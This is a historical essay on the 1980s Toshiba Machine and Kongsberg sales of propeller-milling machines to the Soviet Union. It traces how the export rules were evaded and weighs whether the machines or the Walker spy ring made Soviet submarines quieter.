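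Numerical control guides a machine tool with a list of numbers instead of a worker's hands. Wicken's Norwegian study *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (1988, roughly "quiet propeller in a political storm") describes the early systems. A programmer wrote out every movement of the tool as numbers and punched them into a paper tape. The machine read the tape and sent matching electrical signals to the motors that moved the tool. It made the same movements every time, so it could cut seven nearly identical blades.

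A milling machine has to move along several axes at once to follow a curved surface. Three axes can bring the tip of the cutter to any point, but the cutter always faces the same way. Two more axes let it tilt, so it can stay at a chosen angle to the propeller blade as the slope changes.

The extra tilt gives a smoother surface. A cutter with a rounded end leaves a series of parallel grooves with ridges between them. On a nearly flat surface the height of the ridges is about

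*s*² ÷ 8*R*

where *s* is the distance between grooves and *R* the radius of the cutter's end. With a radius of 25 millimetres and grooves 10 millimetres apart, the ridges are half a millimetre high, and someone has to grind them off by hand. A five-axis machine can use a wide, flat cutter instead. If the cutter has a radius of 100 millimetres and leans 5 degrees from the surface, its groove is as shallow as one from a ball more than a metre in radius. With the same spacing, the ridges are then only about a hundredth of a millimetre high, and much less handwork remains.

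A nine-axis milling machine can in principle cut the same shapes as a five-axis one, because five axes are enough to put a cutter at any position and angle. The extra axes can let the machine turn the propeller or move more of its own parts, and so reach more of the surface in a single set-up. Each time workers unclamp a large propeller and set it up again, they risk shifting it slightly, and the new cuts may not line up with the old ones. According to a magazine article in a press file at the Reagan Library (1987), Toshiba Machine's nine-axis model could hold a rough propeller more than 30 feet across in an almost unlimited number of precise positions.

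### French machines with Norwegian controls

Kongsberg, Norway's state-owned arms maker, entered this business through shipbuilding. In the 1960s and 1970s, it had up to 70 or 80 per cent of the world market for numerical controls on flame cutters, the machines that cut steel plates for ships' hulls. Norway's trade ministry had encouraged trade with Eastern Europe since 1963, partly in the hope of improving relations. Kongsberg first sold numerical controls to the Soviet Union in 1974, for flame cutters and drawing machines at a Leningrad shipyard.

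The company had more trouble selling controls for ordinary machine tools against much larger American and European makers, so it specialised in controls for complicated machines. Between 1974 and 1976, it supplied computer controls to the French company Forest, later called Forest Line, for five-axis milling machines that Forest sold to the Soviet Union. Some of these machines went to the Baltic Shipyard in Leningrad and to a shipyard in Kiev, where they cut propellers.

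It was unclear whether these sales were legal. CoCom restricted numerical controls, but its rules may not yet have covered the newer kind built around a programmable computer. When a CoCom working group discussed the French machines in 1976, the Americans and British thought the embargo covered the whole package. The French disagreed, and had not asked CoCom for permission.

*The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes a similar quarrel from the same year. An American company, Cyril Bath, wanted to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses. The US government refused, then changed its mind because the Soviets could get comparable presses from France. CoCom blocked the sale anyway, because the French had never admitted supplying any. Cyril Bath lost the order, although the Soviets had already obtained similar equipment.

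After the 1976 meeting, the rules became clearer and stricter. Companies could sell numerical controls to the Soviet bloc only if the controls used fixed circuits instead of a programmable computer and coordinated no more than two axes at once. Two axes are enough to turn a round shape on a lathe, but not to follow the surface of a twisted blade. Kongsberg's main product, the CNC2000, met neither condition. In 1977 the company introduced a restricted version for the East, the NC2000.

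### The order for four nine-axis machines

In late 1979 (Wicken) or early 1980 (Wrubel), the Soviet trade organisation Tekmashimport asked a small Japanese trading company, Wako Koeki, to find a supplier of propeller-milling machines. Wako's Moscow representative, Hitori Kumagai, took the request to Toshiba Machine, which sent Ryozo Hayashi to negotiate. The article in the Reagan Library file says that a Toshiba Machine salesman brought a catalogue to a meeting with Anatoly Troitsky, a Tekmashimport official and KGB officer, but the Soviets already knew which machine they wanted.

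The MBP-110 propeller-milling machine stood two storeys high and weighed 100 to 120 tonnes. It could cut propellers up to 11 metres across and move along nine axes at once. Tekmashimport ordered four for about $17 million.

The Soviets insisted on controls from Kongsberg. Wicken found no recorded reason, but notes that Kongsberg had recently won a large Soviet order for 58 controls at Atommash, a plant in Volgodonsk that made equipment for nuclear power stations. The Baltic Shipyard already used propeller machines with Kongsberg controls, so its staff may have wanted a system they knew.

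Officials were watching Wako over its trade with Vietnam, so it could not easily handle the export itself. C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading houses and Toshiba Machine's usual export broker, took over. Toshiba Machine later admitted that it had used its regular broker to avoid suspicion.

Wrubel lists five contracts, all from 1981. C. Itoh agreed to supply Tekmashimport with four milling machines, whose type the contract did not specify, with spare parts and five years of service. Kongsberg made one contract with Tekmashimport for the controls and their servicing, and another with Toshiba Machine, which would install the controls in the MBP-110s before shipping them. In the other two, Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg each promised Wako a finder's fee. Kongsberg's negotiators, led by its British sales manager, Bernard John Green, signed on 24 April 1981. Kongsberg's share was worth about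 $2 million and included computers for programming the machines.

### False descriptions

On 19 May 1981 Toshiba Machine applied to Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) for permission to export a different machine, the TDP 70/110. It said that the machine had only two axes and that the buyer would use it at an electric power utility in Leningrad. The TDP 70/110 did not appear in Toshiba Machine's sales brochures, but nobody at the ministry questioned the application.

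Kongsberg told the Norwegian trade ministry that it was exporting the restricted, two-axis NC2000, but it sent a version that could guide all nine axes. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), Kongsberg labelled the equipment "spare parts" and gave a civilian plant in Leningrad as its destination.

These lies worked because officials checked documents and seldom inspected goods. Wicken writes that no Western customs service had the means to inspect exports physically, so governments relied on the companies to check themselves. Norway had only six officials handling export licences. A customs officer who opened the crates would still have needed some expertise to tell a two-axis control cabinet from a nine-axis one.

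Some Japanese officials may have helped Toshiba Machine evade the CoCom rules, not just overlooked its deception. Wrubel cites press reports of a ministry memo that told the company how to get around the rules. The reports prompted suspicion of ministry staff, but they do not show that anyone there knew what the company was really shipping.

### Installation and training

Toshiba Machine delivered the machines in 1983 and the first half of 1984. Two were in place at the Baltic Shipyard by December 1983. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *US ire grows as details of Toshiba Machine affair unfold*, the two companies had downgraded the machines before shipment, and Kongsberg's employees restored them to full capability in Leningrad.

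Engineers from Japan and Norway made six trips over 18 months to install the four machines, and Kongsberg's staff trained the operators. Over roughly the same period, Soviet engineers went to Japan four times to test the machines and consult Toshiba Machine's experts. The five-year service agreement let the shipyard get help when something went wrong.

An American advisory committee chaired by Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments had warned about this kind of contact in 1976. It recommended that export controls concentrate on design and manufacturing knowledge. It was most worried about detailed manufacturing instructions, "keystone" production equipment, and products that came with extensive information on how to use them. The Leningrad deal supplied production equipment along with software, training and years of advice. Some of the skills involved, such as noticing when a thin edge is bending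 under the cutter, are easier to learn from an experienced engineer than from a manual.

The machines could cut whatever shape they were programmed to cut, but the Soviets still had to know which propeller shapes would be quiet. King's College London and Wrubel both say that Kongsberg provided software for designing propellers as well as making them, while Wicken mentions only programming equipment. The software would have saved a great deal of work even if it only converted finished designs into cutter movements, but it would have been more valuable if it also predicted how water would flow around a blade, because that would have helped Soviet designers make propellers quieter.

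### Four smaller machines

In April 1983 Toshiba Machine agreed to sell four five-axis milling machines for $10.7 million. This time it described them to MITI as drilling machines, and the ministry again raised no objection. All four were running in Leningrad by late 1984.

The smaller machines may have been more useful for submarines. An 11-metre propeller would be wider than the hull of an American Los Angeles-class submarine, which is about 10 metres across. Wrubel reports that American officials at first thought the nine-axis machines had cut submarine propellers, but later believed that the five-axis machines had done so and that the larger ones were for aircraft carriers. A machine that can handle an 11-metre propeller can presumably also cut a smaller one, so the larger machines' size does not rule out their use for submarine propellers.

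Accounts also differ on Kongsberg's part in the second order. The Christian Science Monitor says that Toshiba Machine left the Norwegians out, but a table from the Norwegian police investigation lists Kongsberg controls on all eight Toshiba machines. The police were tracing Kongsberg's own sales, so they were in a better position to know.

### What the Norwegian police found

The police published their report in October 1987. They had examined 141 Kongsberg controls sold to the Soviet Union since 1974 and concluded that 112 of the sales had broken CoCom rules. Their table lists 29 two-axis controls, which is also the number of remaining sales.

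The 112 controls were sold under very different circumstances. Kongsberg sold 32 of them before the 1976 meeting clarified the rules, and the police thought it could not fairly be blamed for those. Confusion about how to request permission for three-axis controls continued for several years after the meeting. Wicken dates the largest and most deliberate violations to the 1980s, when the division that made the controls was in serious trouble.

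Kongsberg sold most of the controls to machine-tool makers in other Western countries, mainly France, West Germany and Italy, which built them into their own machines and exported those. A British maker was also involved, but its two machines went to China. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*, the police also found signs that American companies had broken the rules, and passed the information to Washington.

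The same newspaper article said that all 140 or so devices had helped the Soviets make silent submarine propellers. The police table does not support this. More than 60 of the controls went to Volgodonsk, mostly for machines that made nuclear power equipment. These are the entries that mention propellers:

| Years | Machine maker | Axes | Number | Destination | Recorded use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
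| 1975–1976 | Forest, France | 4–5 | 4 | Leningrad | Turbine blades and model propellers |
| 1975–1976 | Forest, France | 4–5 | 3 | Baltic Shipyard | Propellers |
| 1975–1976 | Forest, France | 4–5 | 2 | Kiev | Propellers and propeller blades |
| 1979–1984 | Toshiba Machine, Japan | 9 | 4 | Baltic Shipyard | Propellers |
| 1979–1984 | Toshiba Machine, Japan | 5 | 4 | Baltic Shipyard | Propellers |

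The true number of propeller machines could be higher, because the police did not know what the Soviets did with many of the others. These include 23 five-axis machines that another French maker, GSP, sold to a Soviet import agency in 1975 and 1976.

The table also shows that the Baltic Shipyard had Western propeller machines about seven years before Toshiba Machine's arrived, and that some of them may have had as many axes as those in Toshiba Machine's second order. The number of axes is a poor guide to accuracy, which CoCom restricted separately. The newer machines may have cut much better propellers than the French ones, and how much they improved Soviet submarines is still disputed.

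### How Moscow acquired Western technology

The Toshiba deal was a small part of a very large Soviet effort to acquire Western technology. The fullest official American description of that effort is the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). The CIA probably wrote it. In *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, the agency's deputy director for intelligence sent someone a copy and remarked that its "graphics and style" might look familiar.

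The paper describes two Soviet programmes. The Military Industrial Commission, or VPK, ran one to obtain documents and single examples of equipment that Soviet designers could study and copy. Weapons designers submitted requests, which the commission assigned to the KGB, Soviet military intelligence (the GRU) and other agencies. In the early 1980s it issued more than 3,500 requests a year for specific items, and the agencies met about a third of them. The programme's budget was around half a billion roubles a year, which the paper equates to $1.4 billion.

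Some of these items were directly relevant to submarine noise. The GRU obtained an acoustic spectrum analyser, which separates a sound into its frequencies, for work on submarine quieting. An engineer could use one to find which machine was producing a tonal, as the Americans had long done with their own submarines.

The Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services ran the other programme, which the paper calls trade diversion. It supplied factories with production equipment in larger quantities, including computers, machines for making microchips and numerically controlled machine tools. Middlemen used false licences, misleading descriptions and fictitious customers. They often made agreements in Moscow, where Western police could not interfere. According to the paper, more than 300 firms in over 30 countries took part. Soviet trade officials also placed legal orders with small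 Western companies for years, until the companies found it hard to refuse an illegal one.

The propeller machines fit this second pattern well. The Soviets wanted them for direct use in a shipyard, approached a small trader and negotiated in Moscow, and the sellers then lied about what they were exporting. The deal was unusual because, according to the paper, manufacturers rarely took part in diversions knowingly, but Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg both deceived their own governments. They did not send the goods through a neutral country, and Wicken found no sign of large profits. American officials wondered whether breaking the rules had become an ordinary part of trade with the Soviet Union.

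The Reagan administration published the paper when it wanted tighter export controls, and the paper gives the impression that Western technology was behind almost everything the Soviet military did. For example, it says that virtually every Soviet military research project benefited, which could mean anything from a copied radar to a single useful document. Its estimates of the money saved come from Soviet managers, who, as the paper concedes, tended to exaggerate. It is more reliable on how the Soviets bought technology, and the Toshiba case later confirmed much of that description. American intelligence received its first reports of the machine-tool purchases only in 1986, according to *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article in the CIA's journal.

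### Why the companies did it

Toshiba, the parent company, hired an American and a Japanese law firm to investigate, and published their findings in September 1987. The firms concluded that Toshiba Machine had knowingly broken the rules, with approval from its highest level. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* attributes the decision to a small group of senior officials. The investigators found no evidence that anyone at the parent company had known.

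Toshiba paid for the investigation while fighting a proposed American ban on its products, and its main defence was that it should not be punished for a subsidiary's actions. The finding that cleared the parent company therefore deserves more caution than the findings against Toshiba Machine, whose president admitted in court that he had broken Japanese export law.

The main motive was the $17 million order. Some employees also told the investigators that they felt justified because companies in other countries were breaking the rules too. They said they had seen a machine made by the French company Forest Line cutting a "very twisted propeller" on visits to the Baltic Shipyard. They had an obvious reason to say this, but the Norwegian police table confirms that the shipyard had French propeller machines.

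Forest Line's owner, Machines Lourdes Françaises, said it knew nothing about such sales. Its managing director suggested that any irregular deal must have involved equipment delivered in the 1970s, before the company took its present form in 1982. This explanation fits the dates of the French propeller machines. But the police also listed ten five-axis Forest machines that went to Leningrad and Sverdlovsk in 1983 and 1984, some for making turbine blades and others for unknown purposes.

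Kongsberg's controls business was losing money, and in the early 1980s Eastern Europe bought about 30 per cent of its output. The company had an advantage in complicated machines, which CoCom did not allow it to sell there. If it obeyed the rules, it had to compete with much larger companies in simple controls. Many European businesspeople also believed that the United States used CoCom to protect its own exporters. A Norwegian engineering magazine complained that American products could be sold to the Soviets almost freely, while Norwegian computers had to be "slowed down" first.

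Despite the illegal sales, Kongsberg decided around the end of 1984 to close the division that made the controls. It still pursued the Soviet market. In 1986 it opened a sales company in Moscow, with Norway's trade minister among the guests, and began planning a factory in the Soviet Union to make numerical controls. The plan collapsed when the company's huge losses and illegal sales became public.

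## Quiet Soviet submarines and the dispute over their cause, 1978–1991

The Victor III, a new version of a Soviet attack submarine, entered service in 1978. The US Navy had expected it to be louder and, by Cote's account, did not appreciate how much had changed until 1981. Admiral Watkins, the Chief of Naval Operations, testified that the Navy had "misjudged the absolute sound and pressure levels" of these boats. "We learned that they are very hard to find," he said. In one Pacific fleet exercise, an American attack submarine imitating the noise and tactics of a Victor III was the only vessel to get through to a carrier group.

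In 1984 Watkins said that towed arrays covering the low-frequency band had still been effective against Victor IIIs every time, and that the Navy was spending more on them so that it could "go after the propeller blade rates". He was defending a budget, but he had no obvious reason to invent a mistake by his own analysts.

Cote infers from this testimony that the Victor III's machinery had become much quieter, leaving the blade-rate tonal, at around 10 hertz, as the best sound to listen for. If the submarine had still produced the strong generator tonals of earlier Soviet boats, the Navy would hardly have needed better arrays to detect blade rates. Cote concludes that the Soviets had probably adopted rafting, 17 years after the Americans put it into Thresher.

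The conclusion about rafting is less certain than the one about machinery, because better gears and better-balanced turbines also weaken tonals. The testimony does not rule out that the Victor III's propeller was quieter than those of earlier boats, but any improvement was smaller than the machinery's.

### The Akula

The Akula followed in the mid-1980s and was quieter at low frequencies as well. Cote writes that at long range its tonals had dropped below its broadband noise, so it could elude SOSUS.

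If a tonal carries as much energy as all of a submarine's broadband noise, and that noise is spread evenly over 1,000 hertz, a filter a tenth of a hertz wide keeps the whole tonal but only one ten-thousandth of the noise. The tonal therefore stands 40 decibels above the broadband noise that passes through the filter. If the builders cut the tonal by 40 decibels, it is no stronger than that noise, and the filter can no longer pick it out. The operator must then listen for a faint hiss, much like that of the sea, with no tonals to show what sort of vessel is making it.

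The Akula's broadband noise was close or equal to that of American Sturgeons and early Los Angeles boats. The Sturgeons began entering service in 1967 and the Los Angeles class in 1976, so the best Soviet submarine had caught up with American boats that were nine to 18 years old. Cote adds that the latest Los Angeles boats were still quieter. But Miasnikov cites a 1995 press report of a Western belief that the Akula was quieter than modern American attack submarines. The two claims may refer to different speeds, or to different vessels, since both navies kept improving their boats within a class.

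In Miasnikov's own estimates, the Akula comes at the end of a long decline in detection range. The ranges in this table use the same assumptions as the earlier sonar equation example.

| Class | Estimated strongest tonal | Detection range |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel | 140–145 dB | 32–100 km |
| Yankee | 135–140 dB | 10–32 km |
| Delta I and II | 130–135 dB | 3–10 km |
| Delta III | 125–130 dB | 1–3 km |
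| Typhoon | 125 dB | 1 km |
| Delta IV | 120 dB | 560 m |
| Akula | 110 dB | 180 m |

The decline looks smooth partly because Miasnikov assumed a regular 5-decibel step. He had almost no published figures for nuclear submarines, so he started from figures for diesel submarines and assumed that a nuclear missile submarine of the same period was 10 decibels louder. The Akula figure comes from other specialists. The table may understate the improvement, since it gives estimates for the older classes at 4 knots but for the Typhoon, Delta IV and Akula at 4 to 8 knots. Miasnikov estimates that a submarine at 8 knots is 5 to 10 decibels louder than in its quietest state.

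Published noise figures also use different scales. The US Navy measures sound against a pressure of one micropascal, and the Russian Navy generally against 20 micropascals, roughly the faintest sound a person can hear. The same noise is therefore 26 decibels lower on the Russian scale, so a submarine at 110 on the American scale is at 84 on the Russian one. Some Russian figures are for a distance of 50 metres instead of one, which lowers them by another 34 decibels.

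In *Declassified Soviet Sound Signatures*, a post on a forum for players of submarine games, MadMike (2019) gave figures from a declassified 1969 document without their scale. They can therefore be compared only with each other, not with Miasnikov's. At 5 knots the original Victor produced 55 to 60 decibels at low frequencies, where 30 to 35 counted as quiet, and 16 in the higher "sonar band", where 20 to 25 counted as quiet. If this anonymous post is accurate, the Victor was already quiet at higher frequencies in 1969 but was 20 to 30 decibels too loud at the low frequencies, which carry furthest.

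A Russian specialist, V. N. Gorbachev, described the later change similarly at a 1994 conference. According to Miasnikov, who cites him, submarines built at the end of the 1980s had no tonals above 100 hertz, at least at low speed. By contrast, listeners had picked up as many as five multiples of the generator frequency from the first Soviet nuclear submarines.

### Rival explanations and their dates

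In statements collected by Wicken, American officials agreed that Soviet submarines had become quieter but disagreed about why. Shortly before he left office as Secretary of the Navy in 1987, John Lehman said that Walker's spy ring was responsible "in no small measure" for what the Soviets had learned about quieting. Caspar Weinberger and other senior Pentagon officials mostly blamed the machine tools from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg.

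Many naval officers and engineers in the United States and Norway doubted that there had been any single breakthrough. Vice Admiral Bruce DeMars, who headed submarine warfare on the Navy staff, called the recent gains "more evolutionary than revolutionary". Norway's defence research establishment held that many small changes had halved the noise every three years since the late 1960s. A halving is 3 decibels, so this comes to 1 decibel a year. Miasnikov's estimates for missile submarines fall at nearly the same rate, by 20 to 25 decibels between the first Hotel in 1960 and the Delta IV in 1985. This is only weak confirmation, because he assumed much of the smooth decline.

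Melvyn Paisley, an assistant secretary of the Navy, said in a journal published in January 1986 that most of the Soviet advances in submarine technology, including quieting, were "by and large not stolen or bought from the United States". He made exceptions for acoustics and production technology. His opinion is more useful than most of those from 1987 because he singled out production technology before the machine-tool sales became public.

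Dates can test these claims to some extent, since a cause has to come before its effect. *Снижение шумности отечественных атомных подводных лодок в период с 1965 по 1995* ("Reducing the noise of Russian nuclear submarines from 1965 to 1995"; Parkhomenko and Parkhomenko, 2012) begins its history in 1965, two years before Walker walked into the Soviet Embassy. According to Military Review's *Nuclear torpedo and multipurpose submarines. Project 971*, a Russian popular history, the Soviet military leadership ordered the Akula in July 1976 as a cheaper, steel-hulled version of the Sierra, a titanium-hulled attack submarine then in development.

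| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1965 | Parkhomenko and Parkhomenko's history of Soviet noise reduction begins |
| October 1967 | Walker starts selling key lists |
| 1975–1976 | French propeller machines go to the Baltic Shipyard in Leningrad |
| July 1976 | Soviet leaders order the Akula design |
| 1978 | The first Victor III enters service |
| April 1981 | Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg contract to supply four nine-axis machines |
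| April 1983 | Toshiba Machine agrees to supply four five-axis machines |
| December 1983 | Two nine-axis machines are in place |
| July 1984 | The first Akula goes into the water |
| Late 1984 | All four five-axis machines are running |
| May 1985 | The FBI arrests Walker |

The Toshiba machines arrived five years too late to explain why the Victor III was quiet. An American government source told the Los Angeles Times in 1987 that "the submarines started to get silent only after the Toshiba stuff went in", but Watkins had already told Congress otherwise. The source's claim could be true of propellers, but not of submarines as a whole.

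Walker began spying eleven years before the Victor III appeared, early enough to have helped make it quiet. A Soviet programme that began in 1965 was also early enough, so deciding between the two explanations requires evidence other than their dates.

### Did the machines make the propellers quiet?

The propeller mattered more as the machinery became quieter. Early Soviet boats had many other loud parts, but by the Victor III the Americans were listening for the propeller. A machine that made better propellers could therefore have made the Akula much quieter.

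The first Akula is usually said to have been launched in July 1984 at Komsomolsk-on-Amur, in the Soviet Far East. According to King's College London, the Baltic Shipyard had two nine-axis machines in place by December 1983. Its workers would have had only about seven months to learn to use them, cut and finish a propeller, and send it across the country. That was possible, but American officials came to believe that the Soviets had used the five-axis machines for submarine propellers, and those machines were not all running until late 1984. If they were right, the first Akula was probably launched with a propeller made some other way.

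A shipyard can change a propeller in dry dock, so the boat may have received a better one later. The machines were certainly in time for the Akulas that joined the fleet in the second half of the decade. Only the shipyard's records could show which machine cut each propeller.

The French machines arrived in the mid-1970s, early enough to have cut the propellers of every Akula. American government sources dismissed them as the cause of the quieting because Soviet submarines had not become silent while the yard had only French equipment. The Victor III did still have a blade-rate tonal two years after the French machines were delivered, but this might equally mean that Soviet designers had not yet designed a quiet propeller for it. If Toshiba Machine's employees were right about the twisted propeller they saw on a French machine, the yard may have been cutting skewed blades before it had finished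 installing the Japanese machines.

Soviet engineers probably knew what propeller shape they wanted. Wicken points to articles that two Soviet specialists, V. P. Morozov and Y. L. Levkovsky, published between 1969 and 1974, and reports that Norwegian and American researchers who assessed the damage accepted this. An American specialist in anti-submarine warfare told the *Washington Post* that "somebody had to design those propellers", and that the real breakthroughs were in the design rather than the milling.

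The Soviets could probably have made such propellers without the imports. The US Navy had the quietest submarines in the world, yet American shipyards in the early 1980s used numerical control mainly to take surplus metal off the propeller casting, and did much of the remaining work by hand. A quiet propeller therefore did not require a nine-axis machine, though it took skilled workers a great many hours to make. Experts in both countries thought Soviet industry could do this work, but not for enough boats.

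For this reason Erik Klippenberg, the director of the Norwegian research establishment, thought the damage lay in the number of quiet propellers the machines could produce. The Soviet Navy had about 300 submarines, and with the machines it could fit them with quiet propellers much sooner. This is the most convincing account of what the machines did, but it probably exaggerates how much they helped. Soviet yards launched only 20 submarines from 1980 to 1983, or five a year. Even with two propellers on some boats and a supply of spares, new construction needed perhaps ten or fifteen good propellers a year, which craftsmen might have made without the machines.

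The extra capacity would have been most useful for refitting old boats, but a new propeller did the least good on those boats. Suppose an old submarine had a machinery tonal of 135 decibels and a blade-rate tonal of 130. A propeller that reduced the blade-rate tonal by 13 decibels would leave the louder machinery tonal unchanged, so the Americans would have found the boat about as easily as before.

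The same problem affects the most widely repeated claim about the sale, that it alone cut the noise of Soviet submarines to one-twentieth. That is a drop of 13 decibels, and a well-skewed propeller could plausibly weaken the blade-rate tonal by that much. But the whole submarine becomes 13 decibels quieter only if everything else on it is already that quiet. Wicken repeats an American story that the US Navy followed a noisy Soviet submarine to its port and that it came out much quieter. A new propeller could have been the reason, but so could any other repair made in the yard.

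### What Walker could have changed

Walker's documents could have led to quieter Soviet submarines only if Soviet leaders concluded from them that reducing noise was worth the money, or if engineers learned from them which noises the Americans used to detect submarines. The documents could not replace the machine tools needed to cut gears and propeller blades.

The order in which Soviet submarines became quiet does not fit this explanation well. The US Navy was trailing Soviet missile submarines, so a Soviet leader who had read Walker's papers should have wanted to protect those first. But the Delta that went to sea in 1976, nine years after Walker began spying, was as loud as earlier missile submarines, and the first quiet boat was an attack submarine. Cote observed in 2000 that Soviet missile submarines were still louder than the best attack submarines.

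Engineering may explain that. Miasnikov notes that Soviet missile submarines had double hulls, two reactors and two propeller shafts, which made them reliable but gave them more sources of noise. They also carried bigger missiles. The Typhoon had to be enormous because its missiles weighed 90 tonnes each, compared with 57 for the American Trident II. The Deltas were enlarged Yankees, and an existing design may not have had room for rafting. So even if Walker's reports alarmed Soviet leaders, they may have had to start with a new attack submarine.

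The Soviets might have wanted quieter submarines in any case. Parkhomenko and Parkhomenko list four reasons to reduce a vessel's noise: to hide it from enemy sonar, to protect it from weapons that home in on sound, to let its own sonar work properly, and to make life aboard bearable. A spy in Norfolk could add to what the Soviets knew about American sonar, but their crews could discover without espionage that their own machinery made it hard to hear.

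### The Soviet programme

Soviet engineers had therefore been working to reduce noise since the 1960s, yet their submarines stayed loud until the late 1970s. V. N. Parkhomenko, one of the two historians, wrote in the Russian Navy's journal in 1993 that the Soviet Navy of the 1960s was more interested in fast submarines than in quiet ones, and Miasnikov adopts this explanation. The Alfa is good evidence of that preference.

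Miasnikov thinks the larger obstacle was manufacturing. He dates real progress in quieting missile submarines to the Delta IV of the 1980s, when new methods made gears, shafts and propellers ten times more accurate and engineers began to use active noise suppression. He does not say where the new methods came from, so some of the equipment may have been imported. But he does not single out propellers, and gears may have mattered at least as much.

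In Rule (2014), *A Russian Discussion of Submarine Gear Noise*, an American acoustics specialist explains how inaccurately cut gears make noise. Gaps between the teeth cause them to strike each other as they mesh instead of rolling together smoothly. The effect can be worst in planetary gears, a compact arrangement in which several small gears circle a central one inside a toothed ring. At high speed, centrifugal force holds the small gears against the ring. At low speed, they drop away from it each time they pass over the top and knock against the central gear. A submarine with badly cut planetary gears can therefore be noisier at very low speed than when moving faster, a problem that a better propeller-milling machine would not have fixed.

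Many factories had to improve at once. Denisov, Kaverinsky and Maizel (2012), in *Вклад предприятий судостроительной промышленности в совершенствование параметров скрытности кораблей ВМФ* ("The contribution of shipbuilding enterprises to improving the stealth of naval vessels"), describe close cooperation among hundreds of enterprises. All three worked for Rubin, the Leningrad bureau that designed most Soviet missile submarines.

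This literature should be read with some caution. The naval writer Friedman warns in *A Further Comment on Cold War Submarines* that many Russian accounts were meant to show the competence of firms seeking foreign orders. A design bureau has good reason to credit its own engineers and leave out a Japanese milling machine. American officials who wanted tighter export controls had an incentive to emphasize the machine's role. The Russian accounts are most useful for dates, such as the 1976 order for the Akula, because there was less reason to alter them.

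In their history of Cold War submarines, Polmar and Moore admired Soviet design and credited its quality to open competition between bureaus. Friedman replied in a review that the bureaus mostly specialised, and that the Sierra and the Akula might be the only important case of parallel designs. Even that case is doubtful if Military Review is right that the Akula was a steel version of the Sierra. Friedman also complained that the book used few of the Russian histories then available. He thought the Americans had done "far, far better for a very long time" on noise.

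### Why copying took so long

Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that weapons have become so complex that a country needs a very advanced industry of its own before it can copy one. Much of the necessary knowledge is also tacit, held by people and organisations as skill and habit that they cannot fully write down, so stolen documents help less than their owners fear. Scholars of military power have often assumed instead that a country that is behind can catch up cheaply by copying what the leader has paid to discover.

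Submarine quieting is a good test of whether knowing what a rival has done is enough to match it, because the Soviets had unusually good access to information and equipment. An American official told Congress in 1965 that the work involved no real secrets, Walker supplied the Soviets with manuals from 1967, and Western companies sold them machine tools from the mid-1970s. The Soviets still needed about 17 years to match Thresher's quiet machinery and about as long to match the Sturgeon class. If knowing what the Americans had done were enough, they should have matched the Sturgeon class much faster than they matched Thresher.

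But for some of those years the Soviets did not try very hard to make their submarines quieter. If their navy preferred speed until about 1970, the delay before then was a choice. A serious effort that began in the early 1970s produced the Victor III within a decade and the Akula within about 15 years. That was slow, but the Americans had not been much faster. They began thinking seriously about noise in the mid-1950s and put the first Sturgeon into service in 1967. The Soviet case better supports the claim that imitation takes nearly as much work as invention than any claim that imitation fails.

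The rest of the fleet is stronger evidence that quieting was difficult. By the 1980s Soviet leaders clearly wanted quiet submarines, but they had only a few, and most of the fleet stayed loud. At five launches a year, replacing 300 submarines would have taken 60 years. British sources cited by Wicken said the Soviets also tried to fit improvements to older boats, but the big gains came with new classes.

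Quality control was a continuing problem. In May 1989 the Soviet military newspaper *Red Star* published an article about the poor reliability of equipment that industry delivered to the fleet. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Soviet View* (1989) quotes an officer in the article who dealt with missile weapons. He said his staff opened a file for complaints about a ship as soon as it joined the Navy. His comments were about missile equipment, not submarine noise, but a navy that had to accept faulty missile equipment probably had to accept faulty pumps and gears too.

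The machine tools are a partial exception to Gilli and Gilli's argument. A craftsman's ability to grind seven matching propeller blades by eye is hard to steal. Numerical control puts part of that skill into a tape and a machine, which a company can ship. The contracts also provided training and service from experienced people. But the Soviets could not use such contracts to buy discipline in the hundreds of other factories that made parts for the same submarines.

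The Diplomat's *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US Through Intellectual Property* (2019) counts Soviet submarines among the older cases where catching up was still feasible, before weapons such as stealth aircraft made it much harder. Quieting has remained difficult. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Weapons Technology and Export Controls* (2023) still listed it among the weaknesses of China's nuclear submarines, though the commission thought Russian help could decisively speed up China's progress.

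### Years, money or neither

The leaks saved the Soviets little money. The eight Toshiba machines cost about $28 million, a trivial sum for a navy whose budget was dominated by its submarine programme, according to Friedman. The machines were more valuable for the skilled labour they replaced, because a shipyard cannot quickly hire more people who can finish a propeller by hand.

How many years the Japanese machines saved depends on how good the French ones were. If the Baltic Shipyard could already cut accurate skewed blades in 1983, the Japanese machines saved almost no time. Otherwise, without them, the Soviets would have had to develop their own or keep finishing propellers by hand. The purchase took about four years from the first inquiry to working equipment, and developing a machine at home would hardly have been quicker. In that case, the purchase may have saved about five years in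 getting good propellers onto every new boat. It would have saved much less for the first Akula and nothing for the Victor III.

Walker's spying could have brought forward the Soviet decision to quiet submarines by at most about seven years. He began in late 1967, and by 1974 the Soviets could read in the record of a Senate hearing that the Americans had 22 SOSUS installations. They had other warnings by then, so they would probably have taken American listening seriously by the mid-1970s without him. The loud Delta of 1976 suggests that Soviet leaders wasted much of any head start he gave them. He seems more likely to have saved them two or three years than seven, and he may have saved them none.

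Adding the savings together would be wrong, because if the Soviets had started their programme later, they would also have needed the propeller machines later and had longer to find or build them.

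## How the sales came to light and were punished, 1985–1994

Kumagai, Wako Koeki's representative in Moscow, was probably the first person to expose the Toshiba Machine deal. Japanese officials cited by Wrubel said that in December 1985 he threatened to reveal the sales unless someone paid him. When nobody did, he wrote to CoCom in Paris. The Christian Science Monitor, summarising Toshiba's own inquiry, reported that a former Wako employee wrote to MITI, Japan's trade ministry. Kumagai may have written to both.

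MITI investigated in early 1986. Toshiba Machine's employees began destroying documents and lied to the ministry, apparently with their president's approval, and MITI closed the case. Time's *Beware Of Machines in Disguise* mentions "stifled whistle blowers" in its account of the inquiry, so Kumagai may not have been the only person who objected.

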